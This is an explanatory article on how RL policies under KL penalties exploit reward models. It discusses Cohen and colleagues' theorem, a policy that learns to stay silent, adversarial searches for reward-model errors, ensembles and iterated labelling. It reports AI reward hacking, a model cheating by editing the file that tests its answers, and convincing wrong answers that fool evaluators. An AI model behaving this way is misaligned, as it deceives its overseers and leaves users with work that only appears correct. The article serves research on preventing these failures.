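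### Two small divergences and an infinite one

If two towns are each within 10 kilometres of a third, they are at most 20 kilometres apart. KL divergence has no such rule (the triangle inequality), as Cohen and colleagues show with a single yes-or-no choice. Suppose that a person never takes some action, the base model takes it 1% of the time, and the policy copies the base model exactly. Then

KL(policy‖base) = 0,
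KL(person‖base) = log(1/0.99) ≈ 0.01, and
KL(policy‖person) = ∞,

because the policy sometimes does what the person never does.

Training a base model on human text makes KL(person‖base) small, but the divergence in this direction barely rises when the model also gives some probability to text that people never write. A small value therefore doesn't guarantee that a policy close to the base model is also close to the person, and a policy can make the unwanted action common while diverging from the base model by only a nat or two.

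### Why a careful imitator keeps strange options open

Cohen and colleagues prove a stronger result for an idealised imitator based on Solomonoff induction, a theoretical method of prediction that uses every program that could produce the data. A program of n bits starts with a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so shorter programs start with more weight. Programs that predict well then gain weight relative to the others, and the imitator's prediction is the weighted average of all the programs' predictions.

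By the theorem, once an event occurs that has never occurred before, some policy can earn nearly the highest possible expected reward while staying within a fixed KL divergence of the imitator. The limit on the divergence depends on how many bits it takes to describe the event, the reward and the target level of reward, but not on how long the policy acts or how well the demonstrators behaved.

The proof gives every program in the collection a twin. The twin makes the same predictions as the original until the event happens, and afterwards it predicts that the demonstrator will maximise the reward. If the extra instructions take Δ bits, the twin starts with 2^(−Δ) times the original's weight. Data from before the event cannot change this ratio, because both programs predicted those data equally well. When the event happens, the twins together still hold at least about 2^(−Δ) of the total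 weight. The imitator therefore gives any later sequence of actions at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that the reward maximiser gives it, and the KL divergence is at most

Δ · log 2 ≈ 0.69 Δ nats.

(The paper divides by log 2 instead of multiplying, which gives a looser bound that also holds.)

A fixed limit can still be large. If the extra instructions took 200 bytes, or 1,600 bits, the limit would be about 1,100 nats, so the theorem implies little about a single chatbot answer. It matters more for an agent that runs for a long time. At 0.02 nats per token, a policy would accumulate 1,100 nats over about 55,000 tokens. Such a policy could also imitate the base model at first and save its KL budget until a suitable event occurred.

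More training data helps only by making simple unprecedented events harder to find, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extremely slowly. Some simple event is always about to happen for the first time, such as the arrival of a round-numbered time step. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous data sets.

They don't conclude that developers should replace KL divergence with another measure. Under a limit on total variation distance, which measures the largest difference in the probability of any set of outcomes, only the actions that maximise the reward would become more likely, even if the imitation were perfect. A KL limit at least rules out any action to which the base model gives probability zero.

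### A teacher who says nothing

To test part of the argument, Cohen and colleagues trained a policy to play a teacher in a written conversation. Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model without chat training, played the student and also served as the base model for the teacher. A small sentiment classifier scored how positive each student reply was, from 0 to 1, and the teacher received that score as its reward. An episode ended when the transcript reached 256 tokens.

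An ordinary KL penalty was hard to tune. A weak penalty failed to restrain the policy once it had found a high-reward strategy, and a strong one kept it from starting to learn. The researchers therefore built a policy that had a fixed KL budget for the whole episode and chose how much of what remained to use on each token. They trained three policies with a budget of 20 nats and four with 10, and discarded one of the four because it earned much less reward than the others.

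The policies learned to say nothing. The teacher's first few empty replies used much of the budget for divergence from the base model, but the student then began to reply with nothing as well, and continuing the silence used almost none. With a budget of 20 nats, the policy also used some of it to switch from double to single spacing, which left room for more exchanges. A budget of 10 nats was too small for that switch, and the policy was silent less reliably.

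An empty student reply scored a neutral 0.5, but rewards were summed over the episode, which favored short exchanges. Suppose an ordinary exchange takes 40 tokens and an empty one takes 8. About six ordinary exchanges fit into 256 tokens and score at most 6 points in total, while 32 empty ones score 16. The fault was in summing the sentiment classifier's scores, none of which was obviously wrong by itself, so this is similar to an exploitable error in a reward model but not a clear example of one.

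GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of transcripts, and usually preferred the one with less optimisation.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Base model against 10-nat policy | Base model, 84.7% | Base model, 71.0% |
| Base model against 20-nat policy | Base model, 88.7% | Base model, 96.0% |
| 10-nat policy against 20-nat policy | 10-nat policy, 82.3% | 10-nat policy, 85.7% |

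GPT-3.5-turbo is a weak judge by current standards, but a stronger one would hardly prefer a teacher who ignores the student.

The silence may also have been inhuman, but this is less certain. A policy with 10 nats can switch entirely to one kind of conversation only if the base model produces that kind at least once in about 22,000 samples. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you". If they are right, the policy is further from people than from the base model. But they did not count such conversations, and web text may well include blank forms and transcripts with missing lines. With 20 nats the required frequency is far lower, so the comparison is even harder to judge.

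### Why longer conversations did not dilute the effect

Cohen and colleagues retrained the policies on longer episodes of 512 tokens with the same total KL budget, which halved the average KL divergence per token. Empty replies were still about as frequent with a budget of 10 nats, and they were more frequent with 20.

The policy uses its KL budget to switch to silence, which it does only once. If the switch is complete after 50 tokens, silence fills about 80% of a 256-token episode and 90% of a 512-token one. The average KL per token falls as the policy prolongs the same abnormal behaviour, so it is an unreliable guide to how normal a long text is.

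### Probable text that people would not write

Staying silent came to require little departure from the base model because language models assign high probability to continuing a repetition. *FOCUS & RePAIR* (2026) shows the same effect. The researchers pasted a sentence about a cemetery into a model's input again and again, and the probability of each repeated token quickly rose and stayed high.

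*Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) shows that a model can learn to loop even when few of its training examples do. The researchers trained a model on artificial paths through a graph, one in 1,000 of which went back and forth between the same two points forever. Once the trained model had started such a loop, the probability that it would continue rose towards 1.

Bayes' rule gives a simple explanation. Suppose an ordinary path repeats the last move by chance a quarter of the time, while a looping path always does. The odds in favour of a loop start at about 1 to 1,000 and grow fourfold with each repetition. They are about even after five repetitions and about 1,000 to 1 after ten. A policy that always looped would have a KL divergence of at most log 1,000, or 6.9 nats, from a perfectly trained model, however long the loop lasted. The looping paths play the same role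 as the twin programs in the theorem.

Even without a loop, the most probable response can be something nobody would want. *MAP's not dead yet* (2023) cites a translation model whose most probable output was empty for 51.8% of inputs. Among larger models, LLaMA's most probable output often repeated the prompt. The paper found that such failures were more common when a question had many good answers, because those answers share the probability. If a million equally good answers share 99.9% of the probability and an empty answer has 0.1%, the empty answer is about 1,000 times as probable as any one good answer.

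*The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* found that human writing rarely stays highly predictable for several tokens in a row. Meister and colleagues hold that good text carries neither too little information nor too much, and ratings of human and machine text gave this view some support. *Locally Typical Sampling* (2022) applies the idea to choosing tokens, favouring those about as predictable as the model expects on average. In its story generation tests, this method reduced repetition to about the level of human text.

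A KL penalty sets no comparable lower limit on information. It discourages text that is improbable under the base model, but a policy can lower its KL divergence by moving to text that the base model predicts almost perfectly. A filter for improbable text would also accept silence, which is probable under the base model but not fluent, because it does not read as ordinary language.

### How far the result carries over

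Solomonoff induction cannot be computed, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment does not confirm the whole argument. The experiment shows a policy steering a base model into simple behaviour that the base model then continues, but not that policies with nearly maximal reward are generally simple, which the theorem also relies on. The student almost always chose its most probable next token, a setting known to encourage repetition, which may explain part of the silence.

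Neural networks can also be less open-minded than the ideal imitator. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, trained networks to imitate experts in simulated robot control. Away from the demonstrations, the networks became far too certain of what the expert would do. For the bell-curve policies they used, the KL divergence includes the term

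(difference between the means)² / (2σ²),

where σ is the imitator's standard deviation. With a difference of 1, the term is 0.5 for σ = 1 and 50 for σ = 0.1. An overconfident imitator therefore makes new behaviour expensive, even when its own prediction is bad. Rudner and colleagues fixed this with imitators that become less certain away from the data, which helped the policies learn faster. By the argument of Cohen and colleagues, the same change also makes unwanted behaviour cheaper. Language models choose among tokens and train on far more varied data, so it is unclear how often they resemble the overconfident robots.

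Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, tested how well a KL penalty preserves the style of demonstrations. They first trained a model on stories by Reddit users, then used reinforcement learning to train it to write stories that a judge would prefer to human ones. More than half of the model's stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of the human stories. Raising that share from 10% to 50% requires a KL divergence of only about half a nat. The collection clearly differs from what people write, even though any one story might pass as a person's work. A stronger KL penalty brought the stories closer to human ones but made them less successful with the judge.

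Damani and colleagues also trained a model on arithmetic puzzles in which it could cheat by editing the file that tested its answer. The cheating rate stayed above 96% with KL coefficients of 0, 0.001 and 0.01. They attribute this to the penalty working on tokens, while cheating is a property of the whole response. But the token divergences add up to the divergence of the whole response, so the low coefficients are enough to explain the result. One in ten of the demonstrations, which came from another language model, included cheating. If the starting model cheated equally often, always cheating would add 2.3 nats of divergence. At the highest coefficient, that is a penalty of 0.023 points, against a reward of 1 for passing the test.

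For the same reason, the puzzles show a policy amplifying behavior that was already in its demonstrations. The researchers added a discriminator, a second network that learned to tell the policy's outputs from the demonstrations. Cheating fell to 1% when they multiplied the reward by the discriminator's estimate of the probability that an output was a demonstration.

For stories, the discriminator read a short description of plot, style and tone, because with the full text it relied too much on length. Similarly, a participant in the forum discussion of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* proposed checking that text looks normal both token by token and in summary. In another discussion, *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base*, a commenter expects a KL penalty to keep sentences natural but to do little about a model's long-term plans. This is an intuition, but it fits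 the small number of nats that a change of plan can add to the KL divergence.

### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose keeping the KL penalty but replacing the base model with the pessimistic imitator from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021). The imitator keeps a set of plausible models of the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. When the models disagree, these probabilities add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the demonstrator what to do.

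Suppose one plausible model gives three actions probabilities of 70%, 30% and 0%, and another gives them 50%, 40% and 10%. The imitator takes the first action 50% of the time and the second 30%, never takes the third, and asks for help the remaining 20% of the time. An ordinary average of the two models would have given the third action a probability of 5%, which a policy could amplify.

If the set includes the true model of the demonstrator, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrator does. It follows that

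KL(policy‖imitator) ≥ KL(policy‖demonstrator),

so a policy within 10 nats of the imitator is also within 10 nats of the person. This closes the gap in the yes-or-no example. The set includes the true model with high probability if the threshold for counting as plausible is low enough, but a lower threshold also admits more models, and more disagreement means more requests for help.

Requests for help become rarer over time, though they may never stop. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the cubes of the request probabilities have a finite sum. A probability of 1/√t at step t would satisfy this and still produce about 2,000 requests in the first million steps. In their toy example, an imitator considered about half a million possible models as it learned a travel agent's restaurant recommendations. It asked for help an average of 487 times in 32,768 steps, and no client left.

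Nobody knows how to build such an imitator at the scale of a language model. Cohen and colleagues suggest that several separately trained models might approximate it, but warn against relying on this where a mistake could be catastrophic, because the models might all miss the same possibility. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) studies a related but more practical method. The method draws a response from one of several models and is more likely to keep it if the other models also give it high probability. If it rejects R responses in a row, it gives no answer. The probability that it returns an unsafe response is at most R times the average for the s safest models, where the user chooses s in advance.

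Even harmless language models may agree very little on exact wording. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the method still gives no answer in 37% of cases after 100 attempts. A pessimistic imitator for text could ask for help constantly for the same reason.

In the forum discussion of the 2024 paper, one participant objected that the remedy works only until someone wants an AI to do what people cannot. Another replied that if we can extrapolate rewards to a new situation, we can probably extrapolate normal behaviour too. The first answered that rewards extrapolate further, since we can reward a cure for malaria without knowing how to find one. According to the paper, the remedy should allow performance somewhat above human level but may limit what a much more capable system could do.

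Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, drop the requirement to stay close to human behaviour at every step. Their agent maximises reward almost all the time, but it believes rewards could fall to a very low value, −L, although actual rewards lie between 0 and 1. After a long run of good rewards, it has little to gain from trying something new and much to lose. When its expected reward falls below a threshold, a trusted mentor takes over. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if L is large enough, the agent will never be the first to trigger a simply described event. Each extra bit in the event's description doubles the L required.

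This agent is also impossible to compute exactly, and Ebtekar and Cohen have not tested an approximation. It avoids both beneficial and harmful novelty, so it could not reach a simply described result that its mentors never reach.

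## Can retraining remove the errors that a fluent policy finds?

Developers can also correct the reward model's errors instead of relying on the KL penalty to keep a policy away from them. This may work, because more training data made on-manifold errors rarer in the image experiments, although training on such errors did not protect against off-manifold attacks. If a reward model's errors on fluent text are also failures of generalisation, more preference data on the kinds of text where they occur should reduce them. Training a policy helps to find such text, because the policy keeps producing responses that the reward model overrates.

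### Training a policy to find the errors

Bukharin and colleagues search for such responses deliberately. They train an adversarial policy using two reward models, the target R₁ and a second model R₂. For a response y to a prompt x, the policy's reward is

R₁(x, y) − λ·R₂(x, y) if R₁(x, y) > T(x), and
R₁(x, y) − C otherwise.

T(x) is the target's average score for the starting model's responses to the same prompt, and the constant C ensures that the second line always gives a lower reward than the first. They tried values of λ from 8 to 12, so once a response scores above average with the target, the policy gains most by lowering its score with the second model.

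The policy found a different weakness in each of three large reward models. A Nemotron model with 340 billion parameters gave high scores to unpunctuated text, and one with 70 billion gave high scores to long text with nonsense in the middle. Skywork's model, with 27 billion, gave high scores to responses that merely repeated the prompt. Although nothing in the policy's reward requires readable text, only the inserted nonsense is hard to read.

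The table shows how often the attacks succeeded, where success means that a judge reversed the target's ranking. The last column is for a policy trained normally, but for three times the optimal duration.

| Target | Human judges | DeepSeek-R1 as judge | Llama 405B as judge | Overtrained policy, human judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 27B | 100% | 99% | 99% | 20% |
| Nemotron 70B | 83% | 71% | 24% | 24% |
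| Nemotron 340B | 79% | 76% | 82% | 18% |

The human figures come from four annotators and about 50 examples per method, so they could be off by about ten points, but the gap between the directed search and the overtrained policy is much larger. In a simulated version of the experiment, overtrained policies often still wrote good responses with small quirks, such as too much formatting.

Bukharin and colleagues paired each adversarial response with an ordinary one and labelled the ordinary one as better. This needs no human labellers, but it assumes that the adversarial response is always worse. They trained a new reward model on the original data plus these pairs, then attacked it again. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. Using many more than 1,000 pairs made the final policy worse, perhaps because the adversarial responses were too similar to one another.

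Policies trained against the corrected reward models kept improving on the starting model for two to three times as many steps as usual. In the simulated version, their best quality was only slightly higher, so the main benefit was a later and smaller decline. The corrected reward model's accuracy on a public test rose only from 83.3% to 84.0%, so someone relying on that test would hardly have noticed the improvement. The procedure took about three times as much computation as ordinary training.

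*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) reports a similar benefit from combining adversarial training methods. Policies trained against the more robust reward models had a lower KL divergence per token and outperformed those trained against the original reward model. This is probably because a corrected reward model gives less false reward to unusual text, so training pushes the policy less toward producing it.

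Bukharin and colleagues' search can find only errors on which the two reward models disagree. In their simulation, more disagreement tended to mean lower quality among adversarial responses (a correlation of −0.70), but disagreement was almost unrelated to quality among the starting model's ordinary responses (−0.05). The method is therefore well suited to finding odd responses, but not convincing wrong answers that both models overrate.

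### What an ensemble can and cannot correct

Combining the scores of several reward models into an ensemble has the same limitation. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seed, then made five reward models from each. All 25 reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary test comparisons. But when one reward model picked the best of several responses, models with a different pretraining seed scored its choices significantly lower than models with the same seed did. Reward models that share their pretraining therefore share many of their errors.

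Ensembles of five reward models reduced the problem. With best-of-n sampling on Reddit summaries, the summaries selected by a single reward model of the largest size beat those of the starting policy in 85.3% of comparisons. The win rate was 87.3% for an ensemble with shared pretraining and 90% for one with separate pretraining. In reinforcement learning, scores from the larger reward model used as a judge often fell for policies trained on a single reward model, but rarely for those trained on the more diverse ensembles. Scores from another judge, which was not trained on the same preference data, showed more exploitation, so the first judge probably shared some of the reward models' errors.

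Some exploits persisted with every ensemble, and all of them produced readable text. Helpful-assistant policies came to write about half their answers as lists, compared with roughly 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses in the training data. Summaries doubled in length and copied more from the source. When the reward was for factual consistency, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that all members of an ensemble extrapolate in the same way far from their training data. This explanation fits the extreme lengths better than the lists, since lists were already fairly common in the data.

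Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, calculate how much shared errors reduce the value of an ensemble. If the errors of J judges have an average correlation of ρ, averaging the judges' scores works as well as averaging

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent judges. In one of their tests, four judges were worth about 1.5 independent ones, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1.8. The true figure may be higher, because the test used another learned model to measure quality, and any noise in that model looks like an error that all the judges share.

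They also prove that the judges' scores alone cannot reveal a shared error. Suppose five reward models all score a confident wrong answer 2 points too high. Their scores would be the same if the answer really were 2 points better, so telling the two cases apart requires outside evidence, such as an answer key or a careful human check.

On grade-school mathematics, where Afrin and Shihab did have an answer key, an ensemble of five judges picked a correct response from 32 in 10% of cases, only 2.8 percentage points more than a single judge. At least one of the 32 responses was correct in about 37% of cases. The small model that wrote the responses solved only 3% of problems per attempt, so the gain could be different for a stronger model. None of the more elaborate ways of combining the judges' scores clearly beat a simple average.

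*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves the corresponding result for a policy under a KL penalty. As more reward models are averaged, their independent errors cancel, and the policy's true quality approaches that of a policy trained on the average of all possible such reward models. If those models are right on average, that policy is the best one for the given penalty. But if they all score apologies too highly, their average does too, and averaging doesn't reduce how often the policy apologises.

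### Labelling the policy's new outputs

The people who labelled the original data are an obvious source of outside evidence. Developers can ask them to compare the trained policy's responses, retrain the reward model on the new labels and then train the policy again. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) simulated four rounds of this in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. A reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for the human labellers and compared responses to 1,000 prompts per round. The policy had 410 million parameters, and most of the retrained reward models had 70 million.

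After one round of retraining, the true score collapsed once the policy was more than about 200 nats from the base model, but after four rounds it stayed positive even at large distances. Each round narrowed the gap between the retrained reward model's scores and the true scores, though gains levelled off after three rounds and some overoptimization remained.

Training each reward model on the labels from all rounds worked best. Training only on the newest labels also gave better results than the first round, without using more data. This supports the idea that collecting data in the right places helps, even without collecting more of it.

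In the simulation, labellers always recognise an error, because the same model supplied the labels and defined true quality. The simulation therefore provides good evidence about how quickly correct feedback helps, but none about what happens when the feedback is wrong.

### Is it only a matter of sample efficiency?

Adam Gleave, a researcher who works on adversarial attacks, argued in an online discussion that reward models are likely to remain easy to exploit, and that training a policy against one rewards the policy for exploiting it. One commenter replied that a reward model needs to be accurate only for the responses that the current policy gives, and that if people keep labelling those responses, they will see each exploit and correct the reward model's error. In the commenter's view, fragility therefore means only that training needs more labels, and larger models have so far needed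 fewer.

Gleave agreed up to a point but thought the number of labels needed could become enormous. Suppose a policy can exploit 20 stylistic quirks in any combination. A reward model that learns from each correction that one quirk is bad needs only 20 corrections, but one that learns only to reject the exact combination it has seen could need about a million. Gleave also expected training to need more labels when it has to teach abilities that the base model lacks, because it would then take many more steps.

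Attacks on Go programs support the concern that fixing one exploit may not prevent the next. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* describes how Gleave and others trained an adversarial program that first learned to trick the leading program, KataGo, into ending games too early. After the researchers blocked this trick, further training produced another. KataGo wrongly treated large circular groups of stones as safe, so the adversary could surround and capture them. Such groups are rare in human games but arise from legal moves, so they resemble rare fluent responses more than gibberish. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* reports that the weakness persisted even in versions of KataGo trained to resist the attack.

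In the discussion of the Go results, one commenter expected more training to fix the problem. Another answered that few people look for weaknesses in Go programs, so finding no more weaknesses after a fix would prove little. Surviving two rounds of one attack likewise proves little about a reward model.

The commenter who had raised sample efficiency also pointed out that developers can train the policy directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. Gleave suspected that the errors would remain but be harder to see. Researchers later found overoptimization with such methods, which fits his suspicion.

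Gleave eventually accepted most of the sample-efficiency argument for the case where people can judge the policy's outputs and keep labelling them. Gleave thought that, at worst, the policy would move from one exploit to the next, which would make it useless but probably not dangerous. The two sides still disagreed about how many labels training would need and whether the argument holds for tasks that people cannot judge.

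### When continued labelling works

The argument holds only if labelling continues, people recognise the errors, and no single error does too much harm. Gibberish meets these conditions much better than readable exploits do.

Continued labelling would catch gibberish quickly, because a few labels would be enough to reveal the problem once nearly every scored response is gibberish, as in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. The retrained reward model might have other weaknesses of this kind, but each would be just as easy to spot once a policy used it regularly.

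Readable habits are harder to correct because the policy's outputs may include too few answers without them. If half of its answers are lists, half of random pairs contain one list and one non-list, so labellers can show which they prefer. If 99% are lists, only about 2% of pairs are mixed, and labels on the newest outputs carry almost no information about whether lists are overrated. Developers can restore the variety by including responses from the base model or earlier policies, as Bukharin and colleagues did when they paired each adversarial response with an ordinary one.

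People can also easily recognise the error when a response is gibberish. Relying on a language model to do this is riskier. Llama 405B confirmed far fewer of the attacks on the 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model than people did, even though those attacks relied on nonsense. Part of this gap may come from a stricter rule for the language models, which had to give the same verdict whichever order the two responses appeared in.

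For readable exploits, this condition can fail completely. In the study by Wen and colleagues, evaluators approved more wrong answers after the policy was trained than before. If those approvals become training data, the reward model learns to overrate convincing wrong answers even more reliably. More labels of the same kind would not help, because they would bring the reward model closer to the evaluators' mistaken judgement. Better sample efficiency would only make it learn the mistake sooner. The commenter had also accepted that people must be able to resist being fooled, so the two sides largely agreed on this point.

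How much harm an error does depends on what happens before someone corrects it. Users will usually discard gibberish, but a program that passes a few simple tests and fails on harder cases may be in use for months before anyone notices. The commenter expected reward model errors mainly to make products less useful, which would give companies a commercial reason to fix them. That reason is weaker when customers can't see the errors either.

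Gleave was more worried about how an error could affect the policy during training. If training rewards harmful behaviour for a while, later corrections might remove it, or they might teach the policy to hide it better. Wolf and colleagues found that exploitation can cause a simpler kind of lasting damage. When they started each round with the policy from the previous one, the average true score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds, partly because the policy's outputs had lost their variety.

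Restarting every round from the original model avoided this and gave the most reliable results. Gleave had proposed a similar method, returning the policy to an earlier checkpoint after each correction so that the final policy never receives reward for the exploit. Developers must then repeat the training, and they lose any useful behaviour the policy had learned since the checkpoint. Resetting also helps only if the retrained reward model no longer rewards the exploit, so a wrong answer that keeps convincing the labellers would return after every reset.
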